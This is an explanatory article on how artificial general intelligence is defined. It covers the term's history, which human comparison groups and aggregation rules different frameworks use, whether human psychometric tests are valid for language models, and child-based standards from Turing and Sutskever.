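# Defining Artificial General Intelligence: Human Comparison Groups and Learning Efficiency

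## What a definition of AGI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could work across many fields, as a person can, unlike a chess program, which only plays chess. OpenAI, DeepSeek and other companies have declared it their goal. Researchers do not agree on what "general" requires. Most definitions compare the machine with people, but the comparison group varies from children to skilled professionals. Competing definitions put more weight on how efficiently a system learns than on how much it can already do.

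### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud about arms races. The paper argued that AGI and molecular manufacturing could destabilize the balance between military powers. It used the term for systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can take over in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind, such as running a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could do such work.

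Gubrud's phrase did not spread. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* explains why he and Pennachin did not use "strong AI", the term then in use. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built existing systems, and philosophers used "strong AI" for a different claim, that a machine which behaves as if it had a mind really has one. "General" also had the advantage of recalling the g factor, the common element that many psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

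Springer published Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* at the end of November 2006. Goertzel helped organize a first AGI workshop that year, and annual conferences began in 2008. He said in Muehlhauser's 2013 interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* that he learned at the workshop how many researchers already hoped to build AGI but kept quiet to protect their reputations.

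The new name, AGI, marked a contrast with "narrow AI". *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Pennachin and Goertzel, gives chess, medical diagnosis and theorem proving as examples of the specialized areas on which most of the field then worked. The field had begun with wider aims. In their *Introduction* to a later collection, Wang and Goertzel recount how early attempts at general intelligence, such as the General Problem Solver and Japan's Fifth Generation project, fell short of their goals, after which most researchers turned to single problems that they could treat rigorously. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term caught on among people who thought projects like Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov,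 had lost sight of the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took the term as a pejorative. In her view, it split the field into people doing meaningful work and everyone else, although some of the supposedly narrow work, including game playing, later helped advance machine intelligence.

Although it was clear what the term AGI was meant to oppose, its definition was much less clear, and Wang and Goertzel treat its precise meaning as one of the questions that the field exists to answer. One difficulty is that nothing is completely general. Pennachin and Goertzel concede that even human intelligence is "not all that general", since most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract and much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. If generality is a matter of degree, a definition has to draw a line somewhere on the scale, and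 human intelligence is the obvious place to draw it.

### What "as intelligent as a human" leaves open

Defining AGI by comparison with humans leaves at least five questions open: which humans the machine has to match, on which tasks, under what conditions, by which statistic, and how to combine results from different tasks into one verdict.

Chess shows how much the choice of humans matters. The Elo system rates players by their results, and the gap *d* between two ratings predicts the stronger player's share of the points:

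share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner's Elo rating at about 800, an average player's at 1500, professional level at 2200 and the highest rating any human had reached at 2882. Under the Elo formula, a 2200 player should take about 98% of the points from a 1500 player, who should take about 98% from the beginner. A typical adult, who may know how the pieces move but does not play, belongs near the bottom of this range or below it. Human-level chess could mean matching that adult, the same adult after a month of lessons, or a master. Each standard is higher than the one before, and the last is far beyond what almost anyone could reach in a month.

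Computers reached "human level" at chess in 1957, in 2006 or sometime in between, depending on which humans they are compared with. A 1957 program seems to have played at about a beginner's level, though AI Impacts, a project that studies the history and forecasting of AI, warns that ratings for early machines are poorly sourced. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but no program's rating passed the highest human rating until 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902. Even if the standard is beating the best human, the date differs by nine years depending on whether winning one match is enough or the program needs a higher rating. Definitions of AGI have the same problem. For example, Fortune (2026) reports on a framework that compares machines with a well-educated adult, which is a different standard from an average adult or a specialist.

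A definition that compares a machine with a group of people must specify both the group and which statistic of the group's scores the machine has to match. Suppose the task is to translate a page of Finnish, and the group is a thousand adults drawn at random from the whole world. About one of them will speak Finnish. The median score is zero, so a machine that can't translate any Finnish matches it. The average is barely above zero, which is nobody's actual score, and the best person is fluent. If the thousand adults were drawn from Helsinki instead, the median and average would be much higher, with no change in the machine.

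The list of tasks an AGI must be able to do has been shrinking. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how an early notion of AGI included anything a human can do, such as making coffee and fixing a car. When robotics lagged behind computing, most of the field narrowed the list to what a person can do at a computer, and more recently to the economically valuable part of that. Each change makes it easier to reach something called AGI. It is also unclear what counts as doing a task. AI Impacts (2014) imagines a machine that replaces every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. Machines could replace everyone this way without ever being "human-level", unless slightly worse work counts as success, in which case a definition has to specify how much worse is still good enough.

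A definition also has to specify the time, tools, money and preparation allowed. A lawyer will do better with a week and a library than with an hour and a pencil, and machines vary in the same way. Science News reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model cost about $30 per puzzle on one reasoning test in an efficient mode and could cost about $3,000 in a less efficient one. AI Impacts asks whether a machine that reproduces one person's behavior for ten billion dollars a year should count as human-level. It might for someone worried about what such a machine could do, but it plainly should not for someone asking about jobs. Preparation is harder to equalize than cost because a developer's training data may contain the test questions or similar ones, and a person who had studied the answers beforehand would not be a fair comparison.

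The last choice, how to combine the results, gets the least attention. Suppose human level is 100 on each of ten tasks, and a machine scores 150 on eight of them and zero on the other two. It passes if the definition uses the average, which is 120, but fails if it requires human level on every task. The definition therefore has to settle whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. This matters because AI systems tend to be far above people in some areas and far below them in others. A definition could also weight abilities by what buyers would pay for them, but AI Impacts points out that companies already pay more for some machines than for a human, so a microscope might count as superhuman.

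Demanding human level on every task avoids this, but a machine that met the standard would be more well-rounded than most people. If the standard were the median person's score on each of ten tasks, and the ten skills were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Skills do tend to go together, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair and normally distributed scores, only one person in eleven would. Because machines improve unevenly across skills, AI Impacts expects that the first system to reach human level on every skill will be far above it on many.

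Even careful proposals leave these questions open. According to Scientific American, a 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind, which grades systems from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", does not specify the tasks, how many of them a system must perform to count as general, or how to establish the human level on each. The proposal's lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, calls the choice of tasks an active area of research.

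### Knowing a great deal and learning fast

All five choices concern what a machine can do when it is tested. Definitions differ more deeply on whether it matters how the machine gained those abilities.

A definition of AGI has to settle which of two hypothetical machines is more intelligent. The first starts with broad academic knowledge and can draft contracts, read X-rays and translate forty languages, but it needs a million practice hands to learn a new card game. The second starts with no skills, but it learns the card game in an evening, is useful in an office within a month, and could be reading X-rays in a few years.

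A performance definition favors the first machine because it measures what a system can do now, regardless of how it became able to do it, while a learning definition favors the second because it measures how well a system acquires new abilities. The dictionary phrase that Pennachin and Goertzel start from, "the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge", covers both learning and performance. Gubrud's definition leans toward performance, since an army that needs a battle planned has no reason to care how the planner learned to do it. The researcher François Chollet bases his definition on learning.

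In people, knowledge and the ability to learn usually go together, which is why exams work as well as they do. An examiner knows roughly how much a candidate can have read, so a good mark is evidence of both. A machine trained on a large part of the internet could get the same mark without being good at learning. Mitchell argues that a machine's score on a bar exam or the SAT does not mean that it can go out and do what a human with the same score could do.

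The two kinds of definition overlap somewhat. A performance definition can include "learn an unfamiliar job" among its tasks, and the DeepMind proposal does include learning new skills. But learning is then one task among many, and the rule for combining results determines whether a system can make up for doing badly at it. A learning definition measures learning itself, so a long list of finished skills counts for little until one knows what it took to acquire them.

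### How machines learn

Current AI systems complicate matters further because they learn in more than one way. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output, to make the right continuation more likely. Developers then usually train the model further on particular kinds of task. Its parameters normally stay fixed while the public uses it.

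A model can adapt to information in its input without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. If a user enters the rules of a newly invented card game and two sample hands, a good model may play a third hand correctly. The rules are only in the input, so the model can't use them in a new conversation unless the user enters them again.

Continual learning means continuing to learn after deployment without losing what was learned before. New employees do this routinely. It is hard for neural networks because training on new material changes the same parameters that store the old, which can erase earlier skills. This effect is called catastrophic forgetting. Generalization is success on cases unlike those a system was trained on. Sample efficiency is how little experience (how many examples, words or moves) a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

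It is tempting to run these last three together as "being good at learning", but a system can have any one of them without the others:

- A face-recognition lock that stores its owner's face from one photograph is sample-efficient. If it fails when the owner puts on glasses, it generalizes badly.
- A translation system may need billions of sentences before it is any good, and then handle sentences nobody has ever written. It generalizes well at a very poor rate of learning.
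- A spam filter that takes in thousands of labeled messages every night, and still catches last year's tricks, learns continually. It may need all those messages, and may miss any trick that is really new.

A model that works out the unfamiliar card game from two hands but has forgotten it by the next conversation fits none of these descriptions. A definition has to specify whether this counts as the kind of learning AGI requires. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, a short overview, lists human-like sample efficiency among the requirements in active dispute. It also names continual learning as one of the abilities that critics most often think larger models alone will not provide.

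### Dates without definitions

The accuracy of a forecast of human-level AI depends on which humans are the comparison group. A 1950 prediction that computers would reach human level at chess "in about ten years" would have been roughly right for beginners but more than three decades too early for world champions. There is no standard way to adjust a forecast from one group to another, because the gap between skill levels varies by task. AI Impacts (2020) found that programs took over thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman at Go, while image classifiers took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

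Defining AGI repeats this difficulty for every task and adds the dispute about learning. Respondents to one long-running survey are asked when unaided machines will do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This wording specifies the tasks and something about cost, but not whether the machines must outperform an average worker or the best one, and other survey questions specify different things. Two people can expect the same machines in the same years and still give dates for AGI that are decades apart. Until both say what the machine must do and whom it must match, nobody can tell whether they disagree about what machines will be able to do or only about what "AGI" means.

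## Adult performance as the standard

Three detailed proposals compare machines with adults. One uses a well-educated adult, another uses adults who already have the skill in question, and the third uses a representative sample of people who finished secondary school. A machine can therefore pass one standard and fail another with the same answers.

### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" at least equal those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, which the designers of most major intelligence tests now follow.

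CHC theory grew out of the *g* factor, the single general ability that the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904. Later researchers used factor analysis to look for structure below *g*. They gave many tests to many people and computed how strongly each pair of tests correlated. If scores on vocabulary, history and reading tests correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on speed tests, researchers attribute the shared variation to one underlying ability. Raymond Cattell separated fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallized knowledge, which they have built up over time. John Carroll's 1993 survey of such studies arranged the results in three layers, with *g* at the top, a set of broad abilities in the middle, and many narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning, at the bottom (Krakauer, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026).

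Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from this scheme and give each one 10% of the total. They split each 10% among narrower abilities and then scored two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4 and GPT-5:

| Ability (10% each) | What the tasks involve | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
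| Reading and writing | Recognizing words, comprehension, composition, usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, other people's beliefs, planning, adapting to unstated rules | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
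| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently and without inventing them | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting, reasoning about and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%.

The tasks for long-term memory storage are things a colleague or friend does without effort, such as summarizing the ending of a novel draft that the user shared yesterday or formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week. Neither model scored any points for this ability. GPT-5 can use such information within one conversation, through in-context learning, but the authors found no appreciable ability to retain it. They compare this to amnesia and call it perhaps the most significant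 bottleneck on the way to AGI.

Of GPT-5's 30-point lead over GPT-4, ten points come from seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 could not do at all in the authors' assessment. Seven come from on-the-spot reasoning and six from mathematics. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve. Both models scored zero out of four on avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. One question is about Napoleon's key strategy in a South African campaign that never took place.

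Human graders estimate these scores. The framework lists tasks with examples of each, and anyone can assess a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may reach different totals. In 2025, they expected that no system would reach 100% within a year. In August 2026, their website still gave scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% score describes a 2025 system and does not show how later systems would perform.

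The authors say that a score of 100% describes someone "highly proficient" who has mastered all the tested areas, and that by "well-educated" they do not mean having a college degree. Their sample questions require a test-taker to state the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, describe the role of the Guardian Council in Iran, discuss contrapposto in ancient sculpture, and find the value of *k* that makes the integral of *kxe*^(−2*x*) from zero to infinity equal to 1. A chemist may never have heard of contrapposto, and most lawyers could not do the integral. Few well-educated adults would get full marks, so the standard is higher than the one-sentence definition suggests. The paper does not set the scale by testing a sample of graduates, so it is unclear how much higher the standard is, and a system at 90% could be well below or well above the typical graduate.

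The score is meant to measure human-level AI, not to predict whether AI can do most paid work. The paper treats that as a separate milestone, which could come before or after AGI. The score also excludes physical skills, and the paper's examples are all in English.

### Percentiles of adults

Google DeepMind's 2023 proposal starts from scores that people actually obtain. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade systems on two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it does that well. The performance levels are:

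| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional (at first called "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Each of these levels can apply to narrow AI, which performs a clearly defined task, or to general AI, which performs a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A "Competent AGI" reaches the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues think this level is closest to what many earlier definitions meant by AGI. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT and its competitors one level lower, at Emerging AGI, because those systems could match a median skilled adult at short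 essays and simple programming but not at most other tasks. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), systems of about 2024 were still at Emerging AGI.

"Skilled" here means having the skill in question. To grade a system's written English, Morris and colleagues would compare it only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. Without this restriction, a system that knows no Finnish would match the world's median adult at translating it, because most adults don't know Finnish either. With the restriction, the system is compared with Finnish speakers and ranks last.

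A drawback of this standard is that the comparison group changes with every task. A Competent AGI would have to match the median Finnish speaker at Finnish, the median programmer at programming and the median bookkeeper at bookkeeping. Each of these people is ordinary in their own field, but nobody matches the median in every field, so a machine that met the standard on most cognitive tasks would have a wider range of skills than any person who has ever lived.

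DeepMind's second proposal returns to a single comparison group. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) object that existing efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. They list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Hendrycks and colleagues give processing speed a 10% weight. Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but they would record it on every task.

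The proposed evaluation has three steps. First, the system does a broad set of tasks for each of the ten faculties. The tasks should be private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should audit the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format and include some that are easy for people but hard for machines. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Finally, the evaluators calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty and report the ten percentages as a profile.

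Burnell and colleagues suggest that the human sample be a demographically representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school degree. They want to sample widely to capture the full range of human ability. They also want to know how a system will cope with real situations, which call for knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only as adults and sharpen through formal education. The two aims conflict, since the education requirement excludes part of the range of human ability. The second aim also does not settle how much education to require. Many people who left school early manage real situations well, and someone mainly interested in office work could use the same argument to require a university degree.

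The two DeepMind standards can rate the same performance very differently. Suppose 1,000 adults with a secondary education take a calculus test, and 900 score zero because they have forgotten all their calculus. A machine that gets 40% of the answers right beats all 900 of them and 20 of the other 100, who still know some calculus. This puts it at the 92nd percentile of the representative sample, but only at the 20th percentile of adults who have the skill, well short of Competent. Hendrycks and colleagues use no percentile here, and by their standard the machine has not mastered calculus.

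Burnell and colleagues do not name a score at which a system becomes an AGI. In their view, a system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness and is likely to struggle in at least some real situations. They say a system above the median on all ten faculties can match "at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of people are above the median on all ten. Hardly any human would have the third profile they describe, which is the 99th percentile on every faculty.

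So far this is a plan. The paper includes profiles only of hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are largely missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Combining ten scores into one

GPT-5's overall score of 57% is the arithmetic mean of its scores on ten abilities, each scaled from 0 to 100%: 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. A ten-point gain in mathematics therefore raises the overall score as much as a ten-point gain in memory, even for a system that has no memory.

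Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks this is the wrong rule for general intelligence. In people, reasoning relies on working memory and learning relies on long-term memory, so a severe weakness in one ability limits others. Engineers find the same in complex machines, whose performance often depends on the weakest part. Fourati therefore uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*, where *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores:

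M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At *p* = 0 the formula gives the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down further, and as *p* goes to minus infinity the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores.

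GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because the scores are multiplied together and its memory storage score is zero. The geometric mean of its other nine scores is about 58%. Fourati considers the strict rules too harsh to be useful on their own and the ordinary average too generous. He proposes averaging M(*p*) over *p* from −1 to 1, which is the area under the curve divided by the width of that range. This measure gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%, based on an earlier version of the scores in which GPT-5 had an overall score of 58%.

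This 24% depends on how zero scores are handled. Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth, because a single zero would otherwise make the geometric mean zero. His table therefore shows 16% for GPT-5's geometric mean, although the strict answer is zero. If he replaced zeros with 1% instead, a level no human grader could tell from zero, the geometric mean of the 57% row would be about 39% and the area measure about 36%.

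It also depends heavily on one ability. Fourati considers what would happen if GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0 to 30% and nothing else changed. In the 57% row, the results would be:

| Rule | Memory storage at 0 | Memory storage at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 49% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 30% |
| Fourati's area measure | about 24% | about 54% |

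A modest improvement in one ability raises the ordinary average by three points and the area measure by about thirty. The larger increase may be right if a working memory store would transform what the system can do. But this sensitivity means a low area score mostly shows that some ability is near zero, which the list of ten scores already shows more clearly.

Fourati supports the lower figure, 24%, by comparing it with results on harder tests. GPT-5 solved about 10% to 18% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, depending on the version of the model. These scores are closer to 24% than to the ordinary average of 58%. This is weak evidence because the score depends on how hard the puzzles are, and scores on an easier set would have been closer to the ordinary average.

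The strict rules also assume that every ability on the list is essential. A person deaf from birth could score zero on auditory processing, which would make their geometric mean zero even though deaf people clearly have general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues note that a machine may not need every sense to behave intelligently. Memory storage is a better candidate for an essential ability, because people who lose it can no longer look after themselves. Disagreement over the averaging rule is therefore partly disagreement over which abilities are essential, and that has to be decided separately from the formula.

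A further problem is deciding how finely to divide abilities. Fourati also applies the geometric mean within each ability, to the narrower skills that make it up. GPT-5's on-the-spot reasoning then falls from 70% to 19% if the skills keep their weights and to 5% if they count equally, because GPT-5 scored zero on adapting to unstated rules. Its auditory processing falls from 60% to almost nothing. Most people would also score badly under this method. Someone who can't keep a beat would get close to zero for auditory processing, and if the list of skills were detailed enough, everyone would score zero on at least one of them.

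Another option is to set a minimum for each ability instead of averaging. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) does this for a scale of AI levels. A system reaches a level only if it passes the threshold in every family of abilities, and its score in each family is its lowest score on any test in that family. GPT-5 would fail any level that required some memory storage, however well it did elsewhere. Morris and colleagues are more lenient, since their Competent AGI must reach the median on most tasks but may be weak on the rest. However, they treat metacognitive abilities, such as learning new tasks, as a prerequisite for generality.

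Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of Fourati's point. They write that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would be severely limited, and that a single total can hide such a failure. They describe equal weights as one reasonable choice among many and recommend publishing the ten scores with the total. This answers the objection for readers who want to know what a system is good at, but it doesn't settle whether a given profile counts as AGI. Their only threshold for AGI is 100%, where the averaging rule makes no difference because every score is full.

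### Whether human tests work on machines

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) defines validity as whether a test measures what it is intended to measure. Psychologists establish validity with samples of people like those who will take the test. A test that is valid for one population may not be valid for another, and machines differ greatly from the people in those samples.

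Repeating a short list of words tests a person's working memory, because the person has to hold the words in mind and people differ in how many they can hold. A language model still has the list in its input when it answers, so its task is closer to copying from a page. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory of text, but it is not obvious that their scores measure the same ability as a person's score does.

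*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) puts the objection in statistical terms. A common model of test scores is:

score on an item = baseline + loading × ability + noise

An item's loading is how strongly it depends on the ability. Two groups can be compared fairly only if the items work the same way for both, a condition called measurement invariance. Its strong form requires the baselines, loadings and noise to be the same for both groups. Arithmetic problems in English would violate this condition if one group spoke English and the other was still learning it, because the learners' scores would depend on their English as well as their arithmetic. The paper argues that until someone has checked this condition for people and language models, a model's score can't be read as a human level of the underlying trait.

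The condition seems to fail badly on questionnaires. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 language models. These questionnaires usually include items worded in opposite directions, like "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. The correlation between the two kinds of item ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in the human samples but from +0.61 to +0.81 in the models, so the models tended to agree with both. This kind of response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9–16% in people's.

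That result does not carry over directly to the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues use. A habit of agreeing can determine a model's score on items like "I am quiet", which have no correct answer, but it can't help the model solve an integral. A mismatch may also come from how the test was given. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) notes that when a language model's answers don't reproduce the structure of a human questionnaire, the model may lack the trait or the questionnaire may not suit the model. It recommends redesigning the questionnaire before ruling out the trait.

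There is some evidence that scores on ability tests have a similar structure in people and machines. When Krakauer treated language models like people taking a set of tests, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. The figure for people is typically 40–60%. A larger study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer also describes, found about 66% among 591 models.

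A strong general factor in machines may have a different cause. Krakauer points out that early models were bad at everything and later ones good at everything, which alone makes scores rise together. Models also learn from overlapping text, and companies train them with known benchmarks in mind. Among models from late 2024 onward, the factor accounted for only 64% of the variation on a slightly smaller set of tests, though there were just four such models. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the scores are better described as achievement than as intelligence, because they resembled crystallized knowledge and showed little sign of fluid reasoning.

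The GPT-5 row shows how a scheme designed for humans can mislead when applied to machines. In people, wide knowledge is evidence of a working long-term memory, because they had to remember what they learned. GPT-5 scores 90% on knowledge but zero on memory storage. Its knowledge came from training, which ended before anyone used it. Hendrycks and colleagues test the two abilities separately and so avoid inferring one from the other, but this works only for abilities that someone thought to list. Factor analysis finds abilities on which people differ, so it may miss one that all healthy adults share to about the same degree, even if a machine lacks it completely.

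A related worry is contamination, where the training data includes the test questions or close copies. Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to rephrase the questions or use similar but distinct ones. This would catch a model that had memorized the wording, but it would help less if a company had trained its model on thousands of puzzles of the same type, because the new puzzles would also be of that type. The private tests that Burnell and colleagues propose have the same limit unless the type of task is also new. Training on similar questions hardly matters for a test of general knowledge, but a test of on-the-spot reasoning stops measuring that ability once the type of problem is familiar.

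Machines can also produce an answer without using the ability being tested. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and give two main examples. Developers compensate for missing memory storage by putting huge amounts of text into the model's input, and for unreliable recall by letting the model search for facts. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the first method is costly and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, and that searching a database does not replace a memory of one's own experience. They suggest that a real solution would be something like an added module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it gains experience.

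Morris and colleagues would find it hard to exclude such workarounds, because their first principle is to judge what a system can do and ignore how it does it. Burnell and colleagues also want to test the whole system with its built-in tools, since companies often do not disclose the parts and users never meet the model without them. They admit that this causes a problem, since a system that looks up historical dates shows that it can search but leaves its memory untested. At a minimum, they require that the people in the human sample get the same tools. It is also hard to say what counts as a workaround. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in a mode that can include writing out long intermediate reasoning before the answer, which could itself be called a workaround for weak reasoning. Their most convincing claim is that workarounds fail over longer periods, because it can be tested. If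 a system with a large input and a search tool still recalls the user's draft correctly after a month of daily work, their complaint is much weaker.

A defender of human tests can reply that the tasks are worth doing in themselves, so the ability to transcribe speech correctly is valuable whatever the loadings are. This holds if the score only records performance on the listed tasks, but "cognitive versatility" is supposed to extend to untested tasks. Decades of evidence support that step for people. Krakauer cites findings that *g* predicts school results and job performance across many occupations. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance in machines. For now, a high score for planning is better evidence that a person will finish a long project than that a machine will.

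## Children as the standard

A three-year-old would fail every adult standard, but most three-year-olds will learn to read, do arithmetic and hold down a job. People who describe an AI system as "child-level" may therefore mean that it can do what a child of some age can do, such as solve a maze on paper, or that it can learn as a child learns, so that teaching and experience would eventually give it an adult's abilities.

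AGI can be defined as matching a child's abilities, which is a performance definition with a low bar, or as matching a child's capacity to learn, which is a learning definition with a high bar. A system can meet either definition without meeting the other.

### Building a child and teaching it

Alan Turing (1950) proposed a "child machine" at the end of the paper that introduced his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. He thought a billion binary digits of storage would be enough to play the game well. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people would need fifty years to fill that storage by hand, even if they discarded nothing, and he wanted a quicker method.

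Turing reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. A programmer would therefore need to write only the state at birth and could leave the rest to teaching. Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that the mechanism was small enough to program easily. He assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. He did not expect anyone to get the child program right the first time, so an experimenter would teach one version, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing likened this to evolution but expected it to go faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose the next change to correct it.

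The simplest child machine Turing described becomes less likely to repeat what it did just before a punishment and more likely to repeat what it did before a reward. Turing thought this would not be enough, because a teacher with no other way to communicate can convey only as much information as the rewards and punishments carry. He gave the example of a child who has to learn a poem by guessing and is hit for every wrong guess, which would be very painful. The machine therefore also needs a language in which it can receive orders. Turing left open how much more to build in, from as little as possible to a complete system of logical inference. With such a system, a machine programmed to treat everything the teacher says as true would start its homework when told "do your homework now". Turing thought the machine would not need legs, and perhaps not eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf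 and blind, to show that education needs only some means of two-way communication.

The notebook comparison has held up least well. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) draws on the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's hypothesis that people have innate systems for representing objects, space, numbers and other agents. It also cites evidence that babies understand by three or four months that a hidden object still exists. If Spelke is right, children start with a good deal of mechanism supplied by evolution. A machine that needs more experience than a child may then be a worse learner, or it may be learning things that the child never had to learn.

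In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the OpenAI co-founder, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, imagined producing "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", a great student who doesn't know very much yet but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Sutskever was describing superintelligence, not AGI. He thinks the term AGI overshoots, and said that "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. When Patel contrasted a mind that can already do every job with one that can learn to do every job, Sutskever agreed that he meant the learner.

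Sutskever's evidence is informal. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data that goes into a language model and knows far less, but in his view knows it more deeply and would not make the mistakes that models make. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever thinks this is because new drivers sense at once how badly they are driving, whereas basic reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards, teaches it nothing until it has finished a long attempt. Turing described a similar problem with teaching a child only through rewards and punishments. Sutskever concedes that driving may be a misleading example because evolution has given people such good vision. He thinks that at five he could probably already recognize cars well enough to drive. He considers mathematics and coding better evidence because people learn them well even though they are too recent for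 evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

Sutskever's learner starts out knowing more than Turing's. A real 15-year-old can talk, read and get along with strangers, and has usually spent years in school. A "superintelligent" one would also learn better than any real teenager, so testing teenagers would not establish the standard. A definition based on this comparison would have to specify what the machine may know on its first day and how quickly it must learn a job. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, the machine would probably miss many of the marks for general knowledge on that day, even if it could earn them within a few years.

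### A preschool for machines

A group of AGI researchers who met in Knoxville, Tennessee, in October 2009 tried to turn child development into a series of tests. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) took their goal from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who wanted systems that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs humans do. Because projects in the field had very different starting points, the group used human development from birth to adulthood as a shared framework.

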